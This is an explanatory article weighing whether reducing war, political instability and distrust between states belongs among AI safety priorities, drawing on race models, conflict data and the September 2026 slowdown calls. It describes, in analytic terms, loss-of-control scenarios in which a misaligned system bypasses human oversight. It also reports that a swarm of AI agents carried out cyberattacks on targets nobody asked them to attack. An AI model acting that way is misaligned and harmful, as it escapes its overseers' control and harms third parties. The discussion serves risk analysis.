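# Should reducing conflict, political instability and distrust be an AI safety priority?

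## What is being proposed, and who proposes it?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Most of it focuses on the technology and the companies that develop it. Alignment researchers try to build systems that pursue the goals people intend, evaluators test new models for dangerous abilities, engineers monitor what models do in use, and legislators write rules for developers. Some researchers want to add work on reducing hostility between states, preventing wars, making domestic politics more stable, and rebuilding trust and communication. They argue that political conditions shape how people build and use advanced AI, and that hostile or chaotic conditions lead to worse decisions about it.

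Writers on AI catastrophe discuss loss of control more than any other danger. In this scenario, AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 survey of possible causes, describes the usual version, in which a highly capable system whose goals do not fully match human ones bypasses human oversight because it stands in the way. The survey also lists war as a separate route from AI to catastrophe, since AI could make weapons more powerful or help a military crisis escalate. Accounts of what could go wrong therefore already include conflict, but people disagree over whether those who work on AI safety should try to reduce it.

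The usual argument linking conflict, instability and distrust to AI safety is that a race to build powerful AI first tempts each side to give up safety for speed. *Global, selective, or both?*, a 2026 article on AI governance, describes a commercial version of this race, in which countries neglect AI safety in the hope that light rules will let local companies thrive. The article treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does what makes sense for itself but all end up worse off.

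### Who makes the case

The argument predates today's AI systems. In *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, a talk to the effective altruism movement, Tse (2018) compared great power conflict to tobacco. Tobacco kills through many diseases, and conflict could lead to catastrophe by many routes, some of them indirect. One indirect route Tse described is rivalry, which makes countries willing to take risks to get a technology first, as when India began a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China.

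Several others have since taken up the theme.

- The philosopher Toby Ord treats war between great powers as a risk factor for existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.
- Stephen Clare argues, in 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a profile for people choosing a career, that tension between great powers makes new technologies more dangerous even if no war follows.
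- Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024), expects the risk of all-out war to rise once AI automates research and technology starts to change very fast.
- Elias Carayannis and John Draper propose a universal peace treaty as protection against a war that superintelligent AI directs or makes possible.
- Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the field has neglected civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts, though they call the link from these wars to loss of control their most speculative.

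A great power is a state able to project military force worldwide, such as the United States, China or Russia, but authors differ on which states qualify. Tse counts the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include Britain and France. Clare leaves those two out and adds India. Only Clare would therefore count a war between China and India as a great-power war, so different authors' forecasts of "great power war" may not cover the same events. International tension is a looser term for the level of hostility and suspicion between states, whether or not they are fighting.

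### Three claims that often run together

Someone who says that peace matters for AI safety may mean any of three things. The precondition claim is that nobody can deploy advanced AI safely until hostility, war and distrust have declined. The risk-factor claim is that these conditions add to the danger from AI, alongside other causes. The priority claim is that people should work to reduce them. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often treat arguments for one as arguments for another.

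The precondition claim is the most demanding. One workable way to deploy AI safely among hostile states would refute it. It also needs a threshold for how much conflict is acceptable, because the world has never been free of war, and requiring complete peace would amount to saying that advanced AI can never be safe. Some proposals start from the opposite assumption. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in AI. Verification (ways for each party to check on the others) is central to it because the parties do not trust each other. Meanwhile, armed forces already routinely use AI-assisted targeting and autonomous weapons in war, according to *Global trends in armed conflict*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If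 the precondition claim is true, it supports holding AI back as much as it supports making peace.

The risk-factor claim is much easier to establish, because it requires only one plausible path from hostility to careless development. That is why so many people accept it, but accepting it does little to settle what to do. Any decision depends on how much hostility adds to the risk and whether anyone can reduce that hostility at a reasonable cost.

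Clare accepts the risk-factor claim but rejects the priority claim, at least for most people. Clare calls international tension an existential risk factor and identifies five routes by which great-power conflict could end in existential catastrophe: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. Lower tension would reduce all five risks, but Clare guesses that cutting the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than cutting a specific risk, such as a biotechnology catastrophe, by the same amount. On that estimate, the extra difficulty outweighs the benefit of reducing five risks together. The profile therefore advises readers to choose a specific risk unless they would be at least two or three times more effective working on war. Clare describes the calculation as very rough and possibly wrong, and 80,000 Hours still recommends the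 work to people who suit it well.

The word "priority" causes trouble of its own, because it can refer to the choices of researchers, funders or governments.

For a researcher, setting this priority means deciding how to spend a career. Someone who trained in machine learning has little to offer a ceasefire negotiation, and learning diplomacy would take years away from work on alignment or testing. But a technical researcher could take up work that falls between the two without changing profession. For example, Forethought's *Our research* lists a March 2025 piece in which Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt urge people to speed up AI tools that improve human judgement or help diverse groups work towards shared goals.

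Funders want to know where additional money would do the most good. Governments already spend heavily on peace and security, which counts against adding more, but particular projects can still lack funding. Tse pointed out that most research on nuclear weapons policy happens on behalf of governments, and that some think tanks running dialogues between the United States and China lacked committed support from foundations. A funder might therefore finance one neglected dialogue while judging world peace in general a poor use of a grant.

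Governments have tried to avoid wars since long before AI existed, and the US State Department alone has about 13,000 Foreign Service members. An argument about AI could still change which relationships governments attend to first and what their diplomats discuss. One can consistently hold that governments should treat tension between Washington and Beijing as an urgent matter of AI safety and that alignment researchers should keep working on alignment.

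The proposals are aimed at different audiences. Clare writes for individuals. Kempkey and colleagues write for the research field and ask for further investigation, starting with whether anyone can do much about smaller wars. Cotton-Barratt writes about the world's attention as a whole, and argues that misaligned AI still deserves more of it, but that the other ways a rapid AI transition could end in catastrophe deserve much more than they get now.

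Some critics think the goal is too broad or too remote from AI to belong to AI safety. Others think it is too difficult, or that so many diplomats and scholars already work on it that newcomers could add little. Clare notes that specialists in international relations still disagree about basic matters, such as when deterrence works, so a well-meant effort could do harm. Another objection is that good verification could make trust unnecessary. Causation may also run from AI to instability. Semafor's *AI is driving geopolitical instability, officials warn* (2026) reported that officials, executives and analysts see AI itself as a growing source of instability. If they are right, reducing instability might have to begin with AI policy. Finally, putting peace first might increase the danger from AI.

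### Has the world become less stable?

Much of the urgency behind the proposal comes from the premise that wars are multiplying and political systems are weakening. The standard figures on war come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden, which counts "state-based" conflicts. Our World in Data's *Number of states involved in state-based conflicts* (2025) defines these as fights between two armed groups, at least one of them a state, that cause at least 25 deaths in a year. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) reported 61 such conflicts for 2024, the most since the series began in 1946. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reported 65 for 2025, another record. Thirteen of those reached the level of war, meaning at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in the year, the most since 1992.

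SIPRI keeps a separate count, which differs from Uppsala's in some respects. Bartlett (2026) gives the Uppsala death toll for 2024 in *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-based conflicts | 61 | 65 | Uppsala University |
| Conflicts between states | 4 | 8 | Uppsala University |
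| Deaths in organised violence | 187,000 | 244,600 | Bartlett; Uppsala University |
| States with armed conflict on their territory | 50 | 49 | SIPRI |
| Conflicts between states | 3 | 6 | SIPRI |
| Conflict-related deaths | 249,000 | 238,000 | SIPRI |

Both sources show conflicts between states doubling in a year, so that finding looks solid, but they disagree on whether deaths rose or fell. In the Uppsala data, the increase in deaths came from killings of civilians by armed groups and governments. These rose more than fivefold, to about 76,500, mostly because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher, and that rise is larger than the whole increase in the total. Battle deaths in state-based conflicts fell from their 2024 level to about 153,000, according to *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026), which uses the same data. Fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, killed fewer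 people than in any year since 2013.

The record of 65 conflicts also needs some care. Rustad says it is six more than in any earlier year, which implies a previous peak of 59 and suggests that UCDP has revised its 2024 figure of 61 downwards, but 2025 is the highest year either way. The count gives a border clash with 25 deaths the same weight as the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which UCDP recorded at least 94,700 deaths in 2025. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries, with five each in Myanmar and Israel, so part of the long rise reflects more armed groups fighting in the same places.

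The number of conflicts between states is probably more relevant to AI, but it is so small that events in one region can change it substantially. Of the eight that Bartlett lists, four belong to the escalation in the Middle East: Israel's conflicts with Iran, in Syria and in Yemen, and the American and British campaign against Yemen's Houthis. The others are between Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, and Afghanistan and Pakistan. None of the eight involved two great powers fighting each other directly.

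The largest gap in these figures is that they record deaths, while the argument about AI races depends mainly on suspicion between the states that lead in AI. Suspicion can stay high for decades without a battle. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, yet the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. Clare imagines a "tension metre" that would measure suspicion directly. Three researchers proposed something like it in 1974, comparing states' military spending with the spending one would predict, but Clare knew of no attempt to develop the idea further. The evidence that tension has risen is mostly a list of events: worse relations between the United States and China, the invasion of Ukraine, and deadly skirmishes on the border between China and India in 2020–21. The list is persuasive enough,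 but it can't be used to measure how much tension has risen or to compare today's level with that of 1962.

The counts do not explain the rise either. The UCDP researchers link it to the United States turning away from the international order it built after 1945. When Bartlett asked whether American policy had made wars worse, their co-author Therese Pettersson said the data could not establish a direct causal link and the trend began before the current US administration.

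Political instability inside countries is harder to measure, and most writers use democratic decline as a stand-in. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg, which asks thousands of country experts to rate elections, courts, civil liberties and checks on the executive. The report counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Autocracies were home to 74% of the world's people, up from 50% in 2005. Forty-four countries are becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic.

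How far democracy has declined worldwide depends on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, democracy is back at its 1995 level, about 10% below its 2012 peak. If countries are weighted by population, it is back at its 1978 level, because India and other very large countries have become less democratic. If they are weighted by the size of their economies, it is at its lowest level in more than 50 years, with the latest sharp drop due to the recent decline in the United States. The economic weighting may be the most relevant to AI, since building the most advanced systems takes a lot of money.

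A decline in democracy is different from instability or distrust. An entrenched autocracy can be stable for decades, and a country can score well on elections and courts while its citizens trust neither. According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, observes that the present wave of autocratisation is much slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent.

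## How does hostility between states make AI less safe?

Hostility gives states more reason to fear coming second in a race to build powerful AI. Suppose two countries are each trying to build a very powerful system. Testing it, fixing the faults that tests reveal and guarding it against theft all use time and computing power that could have gone into making it more capable. A country that finishes second to a friendly rival loses some income and prestige, but one that finishes second to an enemy may expect the winner to use the system against it. Hostile governments therefore accept more danger for a better chance of finishing first, and each cuts safety work a little further because it expects the other to do the same. Either can end up releasing a system that it would not have released if it had been working alone.

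Hostility between states makes AI less safe only under certain conditions. Safety work has to slow development, which it doesn't always do, since developers also need reliable systems. Leaders have to believe that the first country to finish will gain a large and lasting advantage. They also have to think the race is close, because a country with a ten-year lead has time to be careful. Hostility matters mainly because it changes what leaders expect the winner to do with its advantage.

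A race can also do harm even if no one decides to skip a test. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a race shortens the time left for alignment research, makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety, and encourages secrecy, which weakens public debate. The paper cites a 2020 study that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

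### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

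A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. The model leaves out enmity above 1, where teams would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

The maximum capability µ determines how much a team gains by skipping safety precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, interprets µ as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. A team that skips precautions can easily overtake a more skilled one when µ is low, but gains little when µ is high, because skill then mostly decides the race.

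If two teams have µ = 1 and neither knows how capable either of them is, each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so this raises the team's expected payoff by 0.01 × s × e. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes 0.01 more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore benefits from cutting safety whenever s × e is greater than 0.5.

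At full enmity (e = 1), both teams keep cutting precautions until their safety level (s) falls to 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. Teams have a reason to cut only while s × e is above 0.5. At e = 0.5, it can't exceed 0.5 even when both teams take every precaution, so neither cuts and the chance of disaster is zero.

This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. At full enmity, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it has a half chance of winning and, if it wins, a half chance that its AI works. If both took full precautions, each would expect 0.5. Even bitter enemies would therefore gain from an agreement to take precautions, provided that both kept it.

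Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams with µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

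Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, but by very different amounts. Cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the risk when teams know nothing, but lowers it by only 11 percentage points when each team knows its own capability.

The number of teams matters too. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1. Because enmity (e) is multiplied by n, halving enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams. Four teams with enmity of 0.5 run the same 50% risk as two teams with enmity of 1. Better relations could therefore do little to reduce risk if more teams entered the race at the same time.

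Armstrong and colleagues chose the values to explore how the model behaves, so the percentages are not estimates of real danger. They assumed that every team dislikes every other equally and settles on a single level of safety. They also define "enmity" broadly, as how much a team loses when a rival wins, whatever the reason. A company that would go bankrupt if a competitor finished first has high enmity in this sense, even if the two chief executives are friends.

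The same ambiguity affects models of governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has states choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Its measure of the "winner's advantage" combines hostility with other factors, including how quickly winning produces a military advantage. Diplomacy might reduce hostility without reducing the military advantage, so a government could still fear losing to a country it was on fairly good terms with.

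### When more information raises the danger

The table shows that teams with more information about capabilities can be more dangerous than teams with none. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team reduces safety just enough to stop the runner-up from competing. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity, its safety level is 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take large risks. In the two-team example at full enmity, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2. A team that knows nothing cannot tell that it is weak or that the race is close, so it has less reason to take such risks.

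This counts against the view that communication between rivals always helps. But complete ignorance is probably no longer possible. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know a good deal about their own systems and must decide whether to tell rivals about them. In the model, whether this reduces the risk depends on enmity. At fairly low enmity (e = 0.25), making everyone's capabilities public cuts the risk from 47% to 23%. At full enmity, it makes no difference when µ = 1 and raises the risk from 33% to 42% when µ = 2.

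Rivals can also communicate about things other than capability, such as whether they have stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms and finds that each firm facing a high risk of disaster wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. When the firms cannot monitor each other properly, this lack of information leads to a war of attrition, in which each waits for the others to give up first. The case for showing a rival that you have stopped is much better than the case for telling it how strong you are. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy about capabilities could damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

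Hostility between states gives governments a reason to oppose open publication of AI research, because foreign rivals can read it. Yet such openness could slow a race between companies at home. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI companies and finds that they would slow to the pace they would choose jointly if all of them published their findings immediately. None could then get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Real companies, however, publish late and keep some research private.

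*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested some of this reasoning on people. Participants raced an opponent and chose between Safe development and Unsafe development, which was faster and offered a chance to catch up. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. Their general appetite for risk alone did not explain this. A simple model in which players follow a few conditional strategies reproduced the pattern.

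The experiment supports the idea that competition makes people take risks they would otherwise avoid. It also suggests that a country trying to gain a safe lead may make the country behind it more reckless. But how people play a game is only weak evidence of how governments would act, since governments have advisers, legislatures and far more to lose. The finding also concerns who is behind and how the rival has behaved, so it does not show that hostility makes the problem worse.

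### How AI progress can cause hostility

AI progress can also make states more hostile to each other. War destroys things both sides value, so some settlement would usually leave both better off than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon identified three reasons why rational states go to war anyway. They may have private information about their own strength, be unable to divide the thing in dispute, or face a commitment problem, meaning they cannot make a bargain that both will still have reason to keep after power shifts. Cotton-Barratt applied this list to a period of very rapid AI progress.

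An example shows how the commitment problem works. Two states dispute something worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war and would lose 10 from the fighting either way, so war today is worth 40 to each. One state then learns that its rival's AI programme will give the rival a 90% chance of winning next year. War would then be worth nothing to the weaker state, because the 10 it would lose from fighting would cancel out its 10% chance of gaining 100. Both states would do better from a permanent split, with 55 for the rising state and 45 for the other, than from war today. But the weaker state knows that next year its rival will be able to demand nearly everything. If nothing can hold the rising state to its promise, the weaker state may do best to attack now.

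States mostly keep agreements today because they will have to deal with each other again and can punish a breach. A state that started a nuclear war, for example, would expect nuclear retaliation. Cotton-Barratt worries that a country far enough ahead in AI might be able to prevent retaliation, and so would have little to fear from breaking its word. New technology might also let one side destroy another's nuclear weapons before they could be launched. Even the prospect of this could tempt a state to strike before the technology arrived.

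Secrecy adds to the danger. A state might be unable to demonstrate a real advantage without giving its enemies a chance to learn and respond. A state might also go to war because it wrongly believes a rival is ahead.

Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two ways this could end in all-out war. The first is fundamental instability, where the situation gives some state a rational reason to fight. The second is failure to navigate, where a peaceful outcome is available but leaders miss it through confusion, stress, national pride or a mistaken view of what the technology can do. Cotton-Barratt thinks the second is probably easier to prevent, and suggests better analysis for decision-makers, ways of presenting AI as a shared challenge, and early commitments to share both the power and the benefits AI brings. One reader objected that campaigns to change beliefs did very little in pandemics. Cotton-Barratt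 replied that preventing nuclear war requires persuading only a few leaders, who may be more open to argument than the general public.

Friendlier relations between states could well make AI safer when the danger comes from leaders' confusion or pride. They do less about fundamental instability, because a rival's goodwill today is poor evidence of what its government will do with overwhelming power in five years. Slowing the shift in power, or making promises harder to break, would address that problem more directly.

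Nobody knows whether AI would raise or lower the overall risk of war, but that uncertainty is not reassuring when the current risk is low. Cotton-Barratt considers a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall equally likely from an outside view. If those were the only possibilities, the average risk would be about five times today's, because a tenfold rise would add far more risk than a tenfold fall would remove.

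Taiwan is one place where such a war could begin. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. An overwhelming American lead, which many in Washington see as protection, could make Beijing think it had one last chance to act. This scenario is hypothetical, and China has other reasons to act or not act over Taiwan.

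Hostility could speed up AI development, which could in turn increase hostility. War would not necessarily end this cycle. Cotton-Barratt expects that the survivors of a nuclear war would keep most of their technology, fear each other more, and have stronger reasons to rush to build powerful AI.

### The slowdown announcements of September 2026

Events in September 2026 offer a rough test of how much of the pressure to race comes from states. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democratic countries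 coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed only to admitting outside evaluators.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly agreed and promised evaluators the same access, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Altman also slowed OpenAI's development that month and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". It also describes competition with Chinese companies as a key reason AI executives give for continuing to move quickly.

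According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, China could overtake them, and Amodei believes it could then dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but objects that Amodei's essay never explains how a small lead in AI models becomes military domination. A country also needs factories, energy, minerals and trained engineers to use a better model to build a stronger military.

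Amodei's condition implies that if American companies are a year ahead, they can slow down by a year even if relations with China don't improve. Whatever prevents them from doing so is mostly domestic.

Many of the obstacles are domestic. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists competition between American companies, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump alongside competition abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would not do so that year. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* noted that an agreement between companies to slow down could also break competition law. In his essay, Amodei also blames "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom.

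Gan's model suggests that commercial rivalry could produce a very fast race even without hostile states. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power they may use to make AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. It helps much less if only one company holds back, because its rivals slow down only partially.

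The size of that effect depends on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the commercial contest so that companies would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows that commercial rivalry can drive such a race, but not how much of the actual race it explains. It does point to a gap in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, and Gan argues that each company would still gain as much as before by going faster.

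Some critics doubted that the slowdown calls were about safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's remarks on commercial incentives but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. In China, the state-run Global Times called the proposals an attempt to maintain market dominance in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Fair or not, the accusation shows how hard it is for one side to signal restraint when the other expects a trick.

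Commercial and international pressure are connected. The White House has encouraged American companies to compete partly because it does not want to lose its lead over China. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", and played down the need to slow development. Rivalry between states weakens the case for domestic rules that could restrain the companies. If the United States and China were at peace, American companies would still compete with each other and with Chinese companies for customers, but there would be one less major argument against regulating that competition.

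Companies' actions since September suggest that they can slow down a little without waiting for international relations to improve. In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The American and Chinese leaders had met in Washington in September and opened a channel for talks on AI, but Amodei attributed the delay to the need for better security and alignment. However, six weeks is very short compared with the 51 months that separate Gan's two scenarios, and nothing yet obliges competitors to do the same.

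Whether hostility between states matters much for AI safety depends largely on how long a slowdown safety requires. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, and the United States leads China by that long, American companies and their government could gain most of the time they need by dealing with rivalry at home. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, AI Futures Project, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. On that view, a domestic slowdown would use up the lead long before the work was finished, and rivalry with China would become the main obstacle to slowing down further.

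## Do wars make loss of control over AI more likely?

The United States and China are rivals but are not at war with each other. Most of today's wars take place elsewhere, often in countries that build no advanced AI. Kempkey and colleagues investigated whether these wars could still contribute to an AI catastrophe. They studied non-great-power conflict, which means any war not fought directly between great powers. This includes civil wars, proxy wars in which outside powers back local forces, and wars between a great power and a weaker state. Such wars can be very large, as with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the American war on Iran.

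The paper's default assumption, or null hypothesis, is that smaller wars are a much less important source of catastrophic risk than great power war. The alternative is that the two are within a factor of ten of each other. The paper finds the null hypothesis poorly supported for two of the three dangers it examines, great power war and catastrophic terrorism, and leaves the question open for the third, loss of control over AI. But it doesn't estimate the risk from great power war, so it can't compare that risk with the risk from smaller wars. It shows that several plausible paths lead from smaller wars to catastrophe, and argues that anyone who wants to ignore those wars should have to give reasons.

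For each danger, Kempkey and colleagues modelled the chain of causes leading from a war to the harm. For great power war and terrorism, they also wrote formulas that multiply several factors. They used past cases and published research to judge whether smaller wars combined with better AI would increase each factor. They stated these judgements in the terms British intelligence analysts use. According to the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), a "realistic possibility" means a chance of about 40% to just under 50%, "likely or probable" means 55% to 75%, and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%.

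These ratings measure how confident the researchers are that a factor will rise, not how much danger wars add. If a factor is "highly likely" to rise, they are 80% to 90% confident that it will rise, perhaps by very little. A factor that will almost certainly rise by 1% would get a higher rating than one with an even chance of tripling. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the scale suits events that either happen or don't. They also often use "somewhat likely", which isn't on the British scale and so has no percentage attached.

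### Could a smaller war draw in the great powers?

The first of their two formulas for great power war is event-centred. It follows a single conflict as it grows:

Great power war = conflict rate × involvement rate × escalation rate × (1 − de-escalation rate)

They worry most about the South China Sea, where China and the Philippines have a dispute that has not become a war.

| Term | Meaning | In the South China Sea |
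|---|---|---|
| Conflict rate | How often smaller conflicts arise that great powers have some reason to join, such as an alliance or nearby territory | China puts pressure on Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal, short of open attack |
| Involvement rate | The chance that great powers take part on opposing sides | China is already a party, and the United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines. In past conflicts, allies acted on specific military commitments about 75% of the time |
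| Escalation rate | The chance that their involvement leads to a direct confrontation | In 58 past cases where a great power had promised to defend an ally, the promise failed to stop the adversary from escalating 41% of the time |
| 1 − de-escalation rate | The chance that diplomacy, communication and restraint fail to contain the confrontation | No figure |

Multiplying the figures in the last column would be a mistake. The 41% counts failures to protect an ally, not fighting between two great powers, so it is probably too high for that step. Other conflicts fit the formula less well. At least six outside states support one side or another in Sudan's civil war, and Russia's lease on a base at Port Sudan brings its navy close to American ships in the Red Sea. But having ships in the same sea is different from having armies on opposing sides, so the involvement rate there may be much lower.

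The last term can greatly change the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten suitable conflicts arise in a decade, 30% draw in great powers on opposing sides, and 10% of those lead to a confrontation. If diplomacy contains 95% of confrontations, the average is 0.015 great power wars per decade. If it contains 90%, the average doubles to 0.03.

The Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars, yet none led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger of escalation was still high and that the two governments contained it, sometimes barely. Both had direct lines of communication and hours in which to decide, kept some distance from the forces they backed, and understood each other's nuclear limits. AI could weaken these safeguards by speeding up decisions and spreading convincing fakes during a crisis, though it could also improve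 early warning. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute, cites a study of war games in which AI-supported decision-making tended towards aggressive escalation.

Some of their evidence for high danger is weak. They point out that American early-warning systems produced nearly three moderately serious false alarms a week between 1977 and 1984, but false alarms can happen without any proxy war. The Korean War would have been stronger evidence. Chinese and American troops fought each other there, so if China counts as a great power in 1950, there is one case of escalation instead of none.

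Proxy wars can also limit escalation. Russia worked through local forces in eastern Ukraine from 2014, which let it pursue limited aims while denying involvement. The sharp escalation with NATO came when Russia abandoned that approach and invaded openly in February 2022. Deeper involvement may therefore sometimes coincide with a lower escalation rate, which makes the effect of any single term hard to predict.

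The second formula is system-centred. It covers the way many smaller wars together could sour relations between great powers, even if none of them spreads:

Great power war = instability effect × baseline crisis rate × crisis-to-war rate

The baseline crisis rate is how often great powers would have serious confrontations without the influence of smaller wars, and the crisis-to-war rate is the chance that one of these confrontations ends in fighting. The instability effect is a multiplier that shows how much smaller wars change the risk. A value of 1 means they make no difference, and 1.2 means they raise the risk by a fifth. Kempkey and colleagues judge only whether this multiplier is likely to rise.

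The researchers think the risk of great power war could rise for political reasons, as when military governments in the Sahel expelled French forces and turned to Russia. It could also rise because wars let countries test weapons. The war in Ukraine has cut the time needed to develop new military technology from years to months, and Russia shares the lessons with China, Iran and North Korea. The researchers are almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes great power war more likely, partly because cheap drones in Ukraine seem to help defenders more than attackers.

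Five variables appear in both formulas:

- **Information:** disinformation makes it harder for rivals to trust each other, both during a crisis and between crises.
- **Time:** autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting leave less time for human judgement and diplomacy.
- **Perceived threat:** the course of a smaller war can persuade a great power to intervene, or make it more suspicious of its rivals in general.
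- **Spread of capabilities:** technology tested in one war reaches armed groups and rival states.
- **Weakening norms:** each time a government gets away with a forbidden or unregulated practice, others have less reason to avoid it.

Kempkey and colleagues recommend these variables as the best targets for research and intervention, because improving one would affect several paths at once. That is a reason to study them, but a variable can appear in many paths and still have little effect in each, or be impossible to change. The researchers also warn that the spread of AI appears in several places, so adding up the paths may count it more than once.

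On terrorism, they think an increase in smaller wars would likely raise the expected harm from catastrophic attacks, mainly because fighters gain practical experience that can spread to other groups. So far, human skill has spread this way rather than advanced AI, and they are unsure whether attacks would become more severe.

### Three wartime routes to loss of control

Kempkey and colleagues give no numerical estimates for loss of control, the most speculative of their three hypotheses, because they think any would give a false impression of precision. They instead describe three routes, each involving a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals do not fully match what its operators intend. War could lead people to deploy such a system too early, give it too much power, or fail to notice and stop it in time.

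In a long war, armed forces may feel pressure to deploy AI early because another month of testing could mean losing lives or territory. If making a system safer also makes it slower or less capable, commanders may accept a less safe version, especially if they expect the enemy to deploy its own. The same reasoning appears in models of a race between AI developers, except that in war the penalty for being slow is defeat. The danger is greatest when armed forces build AI into command, logistics and intelligence, where a misaligned system could have the most access to information and the most power to act.

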